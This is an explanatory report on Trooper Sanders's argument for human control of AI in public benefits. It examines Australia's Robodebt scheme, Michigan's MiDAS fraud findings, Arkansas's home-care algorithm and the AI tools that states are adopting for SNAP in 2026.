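# Trooper Sanders on Algorithms and Accountability in Public Benefits

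## Who Trooper Sanders is and how benefits agencies use algorithms

Trooper Sanders is an American policy adviser who writes about artificial intelligence in government. From September 2019 to June 2024 he ran Benefits Data Trust (BDT), a Philadelphia nonprofit that helped people claim public benefits, meaning government help with food, health care, income or other basic needs for people who meet set rules. In *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI* (2023), his main text on the subject, Sanders argued that agencies can cautiously give AI more of their routine work. He wrote that people must stay in control of decisions that affect somebody's rights, safety or well-being, such as deciding who is eligible and settling disputes.

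Sanders's background is in policy rather than engineering. He grew up in Detroit in the 1970s and 1980s, "adjacent to" poverty, as he put it in *Strengthening Democracy* (2023), a podcast episode from The Pew Charitable Trusts. He holds degrees in international political economy, regulation and law. He worked on White House policy staffs in two administrations, where, according to the Rockefeller Foundation, he set up the public side of Joining Forces, the campaign for military families that began in 2011. Benefits Data Trust's *Trooper Sanders*, a staff profile, also lists eight years running Wise Whisper, a consultancy for financial technology startups and philanthropies. He began working on AI during a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship, before joining Benefits Data Trust. For his fellowship project, "Silicon Main Street", he looked for technology careers outside the technology industry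 for people it tends to pass over.

In April 2022, NIST (2022), the federal standards agency, listed Sanders among the first members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the president. He co-chaired its workforce group. When the committee approved ten priorities for the second Trump administration, Sanders spoke about streamlining help for workers, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025). He has since founded Predawn.ai, an advisory practice on AI and society. By April 2026, when he published *States are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI* (2026), he was president of the State AI Safety Roundtable, a nonprofit that works with state officials and civil society groups.

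### Benefits Data Trust and its $80 billion

Warren Kantor, a former credit card executive, founded BDT in 2005 to see whether the methods used to find likely credit card customers could also find people who qualify for benefits but don't claim them. BDT's analysts compared enrollment lists from government agencies to find, for example, people who were on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, but not on SNAP, the main federal food aid program. BDT then sent those people a letter or text with a phone number to call. According to WHYY's *Philly's Benefits Data Trust shutters after 20 years*, a call center worker spent up to an hour taking the caller through applications for several programs at once.

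In a randomized experiment that BDT ran with a poverty research lab at MIT, outreach plus help with the application tripled SNAP enrollment among Medicaid members aged 60 and over, according to Benefits Data Trust's *Theory of Change* (2023). BDT prepared applications, but government agencies always decided them, so Sanders's job there taught him how the system looks to applicants. He called it "a thicket of rules and paper and trap doors" in *In Data We Trust*, a profile of BDT.

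He and BDT usually describe the problem as more than $80 billion a year in benefits that eligible people do not claim. This is BDT's own estimate, and *Theory of Change* does not break it down. The nearest note there supports a different number, the 9 million people who qualify for benefits they do not receive. BDT based that number on 2013 data about public health insurance alone.

An earlier version of the figure, $60 billion, is easier to trace. In *Feedback on the Upcoming White House Conference on Hunger, Nutrition, and Health* (2022), Benefits Data Trust (BDT) explains that it used the government data available in 2019 to estimate the dollar value of benefits that eligible people were missing because they were not enrolled. The estimate covered six programs: SNAP, WIC (food aid for mothers and young children), Medicaid, children's health insurance, the Earned Income Tax Credit and Pell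 Grants for college. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of BDT's funders, called the $60 billion a "rough estimate" in *Modernizing Access to the Safety Net* (2021) and added that for most programs nobody publishes regular, authoritative figures.

The foundation published a table showing how many eligible people were not enrolled in each of several programs, along with the average benefit. Multiplying the two figures for each program and adding the results gives about $42 billion. The table leaves out Pell Grants and some groups of adults on Medicaid, so $60 billion is believable, though the sum assumes that people who never enrolled would have received the average benefit. *A Safety Net with 100 Percent Participation* (2023) estimated that families receive $220 billion a year from seven programs and would receive $447 billion if everyone eligible took part. That estimate also assumes that every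 program has enough money to pay everyone who qualifies, but a shortage of funding is a different problem from people failing to claim. The $80 billion figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

BDT closed on August 24, 2024. On June 11 its board had replaced Sanders with the chief financial officer without giving a reason, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust, recipient of the $20M MacKenzie Scott grant* (2024). Two weeks later the board voted to wind the organization down, and 273 people lost their jobs. Staff and supporters were baffled. Only the previous December, the board had heard that BDT would break even in 2024 on $32 million of revenue, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust is leaving employees and supporters in the dark* (2024).

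In the closing statement from Benefits Data Trust (2024), Kantor blamed the business model. He said government contracts had never covered the full cost of the service, donations had filled the gap, and pandemic-era donations had not lasted. He denied any fraud or malfeasance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Benefits Data Trust failed to find a partner* (2024) adds that some grants arrived late while BDT was spending heavily on new digital tools. Sanders declined to comment to Route Fifty's *A nonprofit’s abrupt closure puts access to public benefits at risk* (2024), so the public explanation comes from the side that dismissed him. Agencies lost a service that had filed nearly 48,000 applications in a year for the Pennsylvania Department of Aging alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What the loss of Benefits Data Trust means for two government agencies* (2024).

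### One case, from application to debt

Suppose a supermarket cashier with two small children loses half her shifts and applies for SNAP, which the states run under federal rules. Her state can use software at almost every stage of handling her case.

At intake, an applicant fills in a form online, by phone or at an office, and sends in her pay stubs. A chatbot may answer her questions, and a program may read the stubs and fill in the fields. She will probably also need an interview, and many people drop out at that stage. In BDT's pilot projects with WIC, people who had said they wanted to enroll dropped out when they had to schedule an appointment, and more dropped out when they had to attend it.

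The agency then matches her answers against other records, such as the wages her employer reported. The accuracy of the match depends on those records, and a wage report for last quarter cannot show that her hours fell last week. Legal limits on sharing data also add work. BDT complained in 2022 that states could check an applicant's details for Medicaid through a federal data hub but could not use the same information for SNAP, so a family had to prove the same facts twice.

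The next step is the eligibility determination, the official decision on whether she qualifies and for how much. A computer program compares her income and household size with the limits and calculates a monthly amount. Depending on the agency, either a caseworker checks the result or the system issues it without human review.

If she qualifies, she must renew after a set period. Software sends the notice, tracks the deadline and can close the case if no reply arrives, even if she is still eligible. *Meeting the Challenge*, a report by Benefits Data Trust (BDT) on its work in 2022, warned that as many as seven million Americans could lose Medicaid in this way during 2023, as states unwound their pandemic rules. The report also shows that simple automation can keep people enrolled. BDT and the state of Maryland texted 337,000 families that their SNAP renewal was due.

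A computer check may put a fraud flag on a benefit recipient's case, marking it for possible fraud or overpayment. USDA (2026), the federal department in charge of SNAP, compared data from 29 state agencies with federal databases and estimated at least $3 billion a year in potential fraud, waste and abuse. The department called its estimates initial, and in May 2026 it was still verifying the flags with the states. Some flags will turn out to be wrongful, meaning the person did nothing wrong.

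The last stage is debt recovery. If the agency concludes that it paid the cashier too much, it calculates the overpayment, demands repayment, and can take the money out of later benefits or a tax refund. Software can calculate the amount and send the demand, so a bad match several steps earlier can lead the agency to bill her by mistake.

Outsiders find it hard to learn which of these steps a given state has automated. *Benefits Decoded*, from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, plans a national campaign of public records requests to find out. Part of the difficulty is that private companies built most of the systems the Electronic Privacy Information Center has uncovered, according to its report *Public Benefits, Private Vendors* (Fergusson, 2023).

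### Fixed rules, scores and language models

People call nearly all of this software AI, and Sanders does not separate the kinds either. They work differently and they fail differently.

Much of the software that benefits agencies use doesn't learn from data but follows fixed rules, such as paying a set amount to a family of three that earns less than the limit. Programmers must translate the law into code by hand from what the Beeck Center's *Exploring Rules Communication* (2023) describes as a tangle of long documents on separate websites. One mistake affects every household in the same position, but someone with access to the code can find the faulty line. Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme on which Sanders builds his argument, was this kind of software, although he calls it AI. Even a simple formula can be a political choice. Upturn's *Public Benefits* summarizes a study of the formulas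 that decide who gets home care under Medicaid, in which the researchers concluded that these formulas are "political and budgetary tools" and do not meet people's needs.

To build a statistical scoring system, developers feed a program old case files along with the result of each investigation, and the program finds which characteristics were associated with fraud. It then scores current recipients, and investigators start with those who score highest. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used such a model on welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. The scores are based on correlations and prove nothing about an individual recipient. If investigators looked harder at certain groups in the past, the scores will reproduce that pattern. These systems are also hard to inspect. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), reporters negotiated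 for a year to get Rotterdam's model, and they obtained its training data only because officials had accidentally included it in other files.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, produce text. An agency could use one to answer questions, summarize a case file or draft a letter. These models typically fail by producing fluent but wrong answers, and two applicants with the same question may get different answers. If a chatbot wrongly tells the cashier that she earns too much to qualify, she may never apply, and then she would have no official decision to appeal.

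### Two opposite errors

A benefits agency can err by paying someone who is not eligible, or by refusing, delaying or accusing someone who is. Officials use the term "program integrity" for paying benefits correctly, but the term often covers only the first kind of error. In his essay, Sanders uses "true program integrity" to mean both keeping ineligible people from drawing benefits and getting help to eligible people "efficiently, with dignity, and free from unwarranted suspicion". BDT had used the same phrase a year earlier, when it told the White House that benefits policy had for years put fraud prevention ahead of efficiency, effectiveness and equity.

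Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a household reduces wrongful flags but lets more cheats through. In an invented example, 100,000 households receive a benefit and 1 percent of them cheat. A scoring system that catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest households produces 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrongful ones. About 85 percent of the flagged households did nothing wrong, even though the system sounds accurate. If the agency demands stronger evidence, the system might catch 60 percent of the cheats and wrongly flag 1 percent of the honest households. Wrongful flags would fall to 990, but the system would miss 400 cheats instead of 100. Better data, or a person who competently checks each flag before anything happens, can reduce both errors.

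Some errors are also easier to notice than others. An auditor who samples payments will find overpayments but miss a mother who gave up before the interview, because she never received a payment.

A wrong decision can hurt a family much more than it hurts the state. The Rockefeller Foundation reported that as the pandemic began, 37 percent of American adults could not cover an unexpected expense of $400. BDT's 2022 report describes a Michigan father of two who learned that he probably qualified for $578 a month in food aid. For him, one wrongly refused month would be a bigger shock than that $400 expense. Even if he appealed and received the back payment in the spring, he would still have had to feed two children through the winter without it. A state that wrongly pays him $578 loses that amount and can try to recover it.

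Overpayment can hurt the family too, because the agency may demand repayment long after the family has spent the money on groceries. Strict and careless agencies can therefore both do harm, and an agency that counts only the dollars it should not have paid will miss much of that harm.

### What Sanders has said on the subject

Sanders has published little on algorithms in benefits. His 2023 essay of about a thousand words appeared in Tech Policy Press on August 7, and The Philadelphia Citizen reprinted it. In November 2022 he gave the keynote at a data science summit at Washington University in St. Louis, and his organization, Benefits Data Trust (BDT), published an excerpt as *Artificial Intelligence for Social Impact*. He also interviewed other specialists for a video series called "Human-Serving AI", including Karen Levy, a Cornell professor who studies the surveillance of truck drivers.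 BDT's *AI and the Future of Government Services* collects the episodes. In *BDT Launches AI and Human Services Learning Hub*, a post for BDT's website, Sanders answered "Carefully. Very carefully" to the question of how we should use AI to fight poverty.

Sanders's other work is less relevant to this topic. His role on the advisory committee concerned jobs and training. In the Pew podcast, released the same month as the 2023 essay, he talked about access to benefits but did not mention AI. The 2026 essay covers how states should govern AI in general. Searches under his name turn up no testimony to a legislature. Nearly all of the argument therefore has to come from the 2023 essay, where Sanders supports it with one detailed case of failure, from Australia.

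## Robodebt, the case on which Sanders builds his argument

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used tax records to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019. A later government set up a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023, a month before Sanders published his essay. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her preface and overview, which describe the scheme's method in detail.

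### From a tax record to a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years. The tax office's records showed what an employer had paid someone over a financial year, while the department's showed what that person had reported earning each fortnight. Each year, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 of the files where the two didn't match, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, got pay details from the employer.

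Under Robodebt the recipient had to do the investigating. A program compared the records, and the department told her by letter to go online and explain the difference. If she didn't answer, couldn't supply details that explained it, or simply agreed with the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year of 26 fortnights. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, the program recorded a debt. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, and it collected the money from her current benefits or her tax refund, or through debt collectors.

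A simplified example with invented rates shows what averaging does. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500. Spread over 26 fortnights, her wages come to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the program concludes that she received too much:

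(A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 per fortnight

13 × A$450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but the department demands 90 percent of the A$6,500 it paid her, which comes to A$6,435 with the penalty. Both the tax record and her own reports are correct. Under the old procedure, one inquiry to her employer would have shown when she stopped working.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. For everyone else, it tends to overstate their income while they were on benefits, because people claim when their earnings drop and averaging moves wages from the good months into the bad ones. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students are vulnerable to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

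Disproving a debt was hard. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to addresses people had left years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most people it wrote to. By January 27, 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been subject to the online system.

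Answering could also hurt people, since those who logged on and truthfully confirmed their yearly total got no warning that the program would average it. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

### What the government knew

Australian law bases a benefit on what a person earns each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt on its own. In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with it. In February 2015 officials told two ministers in writing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the paper on February 20. Eleven days later officials had a version for Cabinet that didn't mention averaging,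 said no legislation was necessary and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on March 25.

The scheme then survived nearly every check on it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined it in 2017. Officials misled him, he reported that the system followed the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside averaged debts in some cases. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, which made this easier. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the departments did not have it finalized or act on it.

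According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment on the latest settlement, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The commission's figures, three years older, are close, at A$746 million in refunds to some 381,000 people. The debts had no proper legal basis, but some of the recipients had been overpaid and would have owed something on a correct calculation, so 433,000 is not a count of people wrongly flagged.

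The scheme also lost money. The government expected the budget package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. The commission put the net cost at A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

The commission found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme and was confident that there had been others, according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. Two of the dead were men aged 28 and 22. The commission also found that the deaths did not prompt either department to conduct a systemic review of the scheme, Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*.

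### Refunds, settlements and investigations

The government announced refunds in May 2020 and settled a class action that November for about A$112 million on top of the refunds. The royal commission later made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new and more serious allegation, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The claimants went back to court, and on June 23, 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation.

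Most people who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750. Others who can show a loss can take A$1,000. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them. About 125,000 people will share the money, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September, Parliament passed the law that exempts the payments from tax and income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The claimants' law firm expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start on the individual ones in mid-2028, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia (formerly the Department of Human Services).

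Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the anti-corruption inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had acted corruptly. In 2015 Mark Withnell had misled Social Services about averaging, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared four other people, including Morrison, and sent neither official's case to prosecutors because their key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

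The government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). The commission recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations of how a system works, and access for independent experts to the system's rules (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. By February 2026, the government had carried out the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

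Similar problems have continued elsewhere in Australia's welfare system. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume a separate set of automated penalties. According to Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, the department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to follow policy. Advocates complain that the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

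### Sanders's account of the cause

Sanders writes that "the key lesson from Australia is that leadership matters". He begins with Morrison's promise to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". When leaders present themselves as out to catch cheats, he argues, technical and purchasing staff take it as a signal to look for punitive products, which he calls "algorithmic night sticks". The system Australia built pushed skilled workers aside, and its creators never asked how vulnerable people would fare in a fully automated process.

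Officials heard Morrison's message. The royal commission found, in passages Beach quotes at length, that a deputy head of Human Services sent her boss a link to the January 21, 2015 interview in which Morrison described his approach. The boss testified that the language mattered to her because it showed the direction the minister wanted to take. The day after the interview, the head of Social Services met with Morrison and wrote "Welfare cop" in his notes. In *Robodebt*, Moynihan also links the drive against fraud and overpayment to the decision to use data matching, automation and outside debt collectors.

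But the idea predates the interview. Human Services staff had suggested it by late 2014, when the Social Services lawyers gave their warning, and Morrison only took over the portfolio that December. His tone may have made the plan hard to drop, but cannot have been the source of it. The wider push for savings did come before the plan. The government had campaigned on cutting debt, and in July 2014 Morrison's predecessor proposed a committee on recovering debts from the public.

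Others blame lower-ranking officials or earlier causes. The National Anti-Corruption Commission traced Withnell's deception to his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, the failure to involve the department's lawyers, a rushed timetable and a deputy secretary who put unreasonable pressure on her staff. It accepted Morrison's evidence that he never said he wanted to avoid legislation. ANU Policy Brief's *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt* blames the budget process, arguing that a department that only delivered services had no other way to find the savings that ministers and central agencies demanded.

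Political tone better explains why the scheme lasted. In December 2016, while newspapers were reporting many false debts, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, told television viewers, "We will find you, we will track you down." The royal commission found that his later use of the media discouraged criticism and undermined people who complained. Figures that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet took from the commission's exhibits show about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. The government that published them had an interest in blaming its predecessor, but the count is damning because four in five reviews began after the problems were public.

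Robodebt is a poor example of bad purchasing. The department's own staff devised the scheme, and none of the royal commission's recommendations concerns how agencies buy software. Sanders's point about purchasing may be true of agencies that choose among vendors' products, but it needs other evidence.

Sanders's point about the workers is better supported. The savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, and managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. But involving staff was not enough to protect recipients. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases and relied on the same tax figures whenever a recipient did not respond. A worker who has to apply the averaging rule gets the same A$5,850 as the program. The old system protected people because officers had the time and the duty to find out what each person had earned.

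The case also shows why Sanders insists on a two-sided definition of program integrity. The government called its budget package "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments". A budget that counts only recovered money would treat the A$5,850 from the woman in the example as a saving, but under Sanders's definition it is an error because she was eligible for all of it. Holmes described fraud in the welfare system as "miniscule", so a scheme on this scale was bound to reach a great many people who had not committed fraud.

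### Does it matter that Robodebt was not AI?

Sanders calls Robodebt AI, but its core was a division and a subtraction. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who calls it "not technically an AI system". The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, points out that automated decisions of this kind are older than AI.

The slip matters to his argument because anyone who saw Robodebt's formula could find the fault by hand, and several people did. The case therefore offers little evidence about the dangers of opaque statistical models, but it is strong evidence that simple automation can do enormous damage and that a law limited to AI would have missed Robodebt. The royal commission's recommendations cover "automated decision-making" of any kind.

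Services Australia has since begun using machine learning to flag claims for possible fraud. According to Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts*, a trained analyst reviews each flagged claim, but the agency would not say what the model associates with fraud. This model is much closer than Robodebt to what Sanders warns about.

### Would consultation have stopped it?

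Sanders thinks human-centered design, including public consultation, could have prevented the catastrophe. The royal commission found that the department consulted no outside welfare groups and never tested the screens on users. Consultation would probably have revealed the problems with missing payslips, old addresses and confusing forms.

It would have been much less likely to stop the averaging, because officials had already heard the objection from their own colleagues. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body for community welfare groups, wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced wrong debts, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

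The best argument for Sanders's position is that if advocates had seen the plan in February 2015, they could have raised the legal problem publicly before Cabinet had counted the savings. Holmes thought that an open attempt to change the law would certainly have met opposition inside and outside parliament. But officials who were prepared to keep averaging out of a Cabinet paper would have been very unlikely to tell welfare groups about it.

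Sanders's stress on leadership has good support as an explanation of Robodebt. Holmes wrote that "culture is set from the top down" and that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day. But advice to lead well is of little use when the leaders are the problem, so Robodebt also shows the need for systems for accountability. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) recommends these alongside a strong culture of ethics.

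The National Anti-Corruption Commission preferred attaching a written opinion from an independent lawyer to any such measure before ministers consider it, a check that relies less on goodwill. It thought competent independent advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt from going ahead without a change in the law. That seems right for 2015, though by 2018 the departments had an outside opinion and left it in draft.

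Lawsuits by two recipients eventually forced a decision on averaging. When the first, Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who confirmed in September that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The second recipient, Amato, then obtained a court declaration to the same effect.

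## American benefits systems that failed, and those in use now

Sanders supports his argument with an Australian case, but American lawyers and journalists who write about automated benefits more often cite Michigan's unemployment office and Arkansas's home care program. If Sanders is right that punitive leaders cause these failures by steering agencies toward punitive tools and away from skilled staff, the same pattern should appear in both states.

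### Fraud findings in Michigan

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a thirty-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on fraud detection in public benefits.

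MiDAS worked out a claimant's weekly income from total earnings over a quarter and compared it with what the claimant had reported each week. Like Robodebt, it assumed that people earn the same amount all the time. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses his job. For the other seven weeks he truthfully reports no income and receives $300 a week in benefits. MiDAS spreads his wages over all 13 weeks, which gives $600 a week, and concludes that he hid $600 in every week he claimed. The agency wants the benefits back, with a 400 percent penalty:

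7 × $300 = $2,100

$2,100 + (4 × $2,100) = $10,500, before interest

The amounts are invented, but many real claimants faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000. The accusation was also worse than in Australia, because MiDAS recorded fraud where Robodebt had recorded a debt. Fraud normally means a deliberate lie, but nobody at the agency checked whether the claimant had meant to deceive anyone.

Before recording fraud, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched back over six years, so many claimants had stopped claiming long ago and had no reason to log in. The agency didn't email, write or phone to tell them. If a claimant failed to answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud automatically. The agency then sent a demand that left out the facts behind the finding, often to the wrong address. Claimants had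 30 days to appeal, but most heard about the finding only after the deadline. The agency left more than 90 percent of calls to its help line unanswered.

A later review of about 22,000 of these findings concluded that 93 percent did not involve fraud. A federal appeals court and States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) attribute the review to Michigan's Auditor General, while Gilman attributes it to the unemployment agency itself. The agency is more likely, because a January 2017 newspaper report she cites describes it moving on to another 31,000 cases. If so, the figure is more damning, because the agency had reason to defend its own work. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have owed money, because a claimant can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

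The state seized tax refunds and garnished wages to collect the money. More than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy, though Gilman elsewhere puts the figure at more than 11,000. Michigan stopped the automated findings in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. In 2017 the legislature required human involvement in fraud decisions, and the state refunded about $21 million.

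The lawsuits took much longer. In 2024 the agency finalized a $20 million settlement over the wrongful accusations. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that 3,000 people were involved, which works out to less than $7,000 each before legal fees. A $55 million settlement for people who had to repay before their appeals were resolved was still awaiting final approval in April 2025. Four claimants who sued state officials and three contractors got $180,000 from two of the contractors, and the courts dismissed the officials from the case.

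Part of Sanders's account fits MiDAS better than it fits Robodebt. Michigan bought its system from private companies, which supports his worry about purchasing, and the agency dismissed the people who could have caught the errors. The link to a politician's rhetoric is weaker. Gilman describes decades of exaggerated talk about welfare fraud, but she doesn't trace MiDAS to a Michigan leader who promised to be tough on cheats. Money explains why the system lasted at least as well as rhetoric does, since annual penalty collections rose from $3 million to $69 million. By 2014 judges hearing appeals had given the agency ample warning, and one called its evidence "laughable". Agency managers responded by complaining to the judges' superiors.

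### Cuts to home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas changed how it set the hours of home care a disabled person could receive through Medicaid. Nurses had previously used their own judgment. Under the new method, a nurse still visited and worked through a long questionnaire, but software used some of the answers to sort the person into one of about two dozen groups. Each group had a fixed number of hours, which the nurse could not increase. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

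Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state, said thousands of people lost hours. He told Axios, for *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, that officials had not projected how large the cuts would be. He also said that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked, and that he eventually figured it out himself. De Liban was the state's opponent in court, so this is one side's account. But the litigation also exposed coding mistakes. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

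A state judge temporarily blocked the new method, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. In 2018 the judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the agency had not given the public proper notice of what it was adopting. The ruling was based on procedure, so it did not settle how accurate an algorithm must be before a state may use it to ration care.

The Arkansas algorithm hurt people without anyone having to be accused of cheating. Sanders's diagnosis, which focuses on leaders who hunt for fraud, therefore misses failures in which an agency sets out to standardize a decision and harms people anyway. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (2026) covers similar, continuing problems in another eligibility system. Sanders's proposals fit the Arkansas case better than his diagnosis does. Public consultation might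 have stopped the algorithm, since patients and nurses could have pointed out its absurd results before the cuts began, and the agency, unlike the Australian officials, had no legal problem to hide.

### What states run in 2026

Michigan now checks SNAP cases with the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies before the state approves a case, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. A separate program, which the state has used for several years, reads pay stubs and fills in their details for a worker to verify.

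David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told a state Senate subcommittee in March that MiCARA had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. He said it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads, or roughly $100 per case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. A tool that flagged every case would also catch every error, so no one can judge the savings without that number.

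Knezek also gave the senators two different purposes for the tool. He first said it would pick out the cases most likely to contain a payment error, and then that it would find those "most likely for fraud", States Newsroom reported. Most payment errors are honest mistakes by applicants or caseworkers. Sanders worries about this kind of flag because a caseworker who thinks of it as suspected fraud may treat the applicant as a suspect.

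In a July 30 letter to the department, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the ACLU of Michigan objected that the state had adopted the tool with little public discussion and had a financial reason to deny benefits. It is also concerned that the tool may be less accurate for complicated cases and for people with limited English. It requested test results, error rates and the number of denials, and asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. This matters because a worker who sees only a flag has to investigate the entire case or take the flag on trust.

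The department had answered some of these concerns in March, when spokesperson Erin Stover told States Newsroom that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions and use the tool to flag discrepancies. She said the department doesn't use public-facing generative AI to process cases, and that it tells applicants it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes". Applicants would have trouble telling from that wording that AI was reading their files.

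As designed, this is very different from MiDAS, because a person decides each case before any money goes out, and it is close to what Sanders recommends. Whether it works that way depends on how much time the worker has and what happens to her if she overrules the tool. The department has not published information on either.

Other states are buying similar products. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that assigns risk scores to SNAP cases so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain errors. The vendor, SAS, is one of the companies that claimants sued over MiDAS. SAS reported that the system helped find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months, and Nevada says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same system for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida lawmakers approved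 $4 million for machine learning, and seven members of Congress have since written of their concern about spending it on a "relatively unproven" technology.

Some projects are less directly involved in deciding a family's case. Maryland is exploring tools to help verify that people meet work requirements, according to The Center Square's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten*. HHS, the federal health department, uses ChatGPT to analyze the audits that states file on their programs, as Swenson (2026) reported in *The Trump administration expands its use of AI*. When asked about mistakes, the official in charge said the tools examine reports that are already public.

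### The 6 percent threshold

States are buying these tools now because of a 2025 federal law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the new law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost, depending on the rate. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, according to USDA (2026), and all but 10 states were above 6 percent, according to Payments Dive. Michigan's was nearly 10 percent.

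For a state that issues $3 billion a year in SNAP benefits, each step of 5 percentage points costs $150 million. A $1 million software contract is cheap by comparison, even if it has only a small chance of moving the state down a step.

The rate measures accuracy and provides little information about fraud, as USDA (2025) acknowledged when it released the previous year's figures. States review a sample of household case files, about 50,000 a year nationally, and USDA rechecks about half of them, according to FOX 5 NY's *USDA*. Both underpayments and overpayments count as errors.

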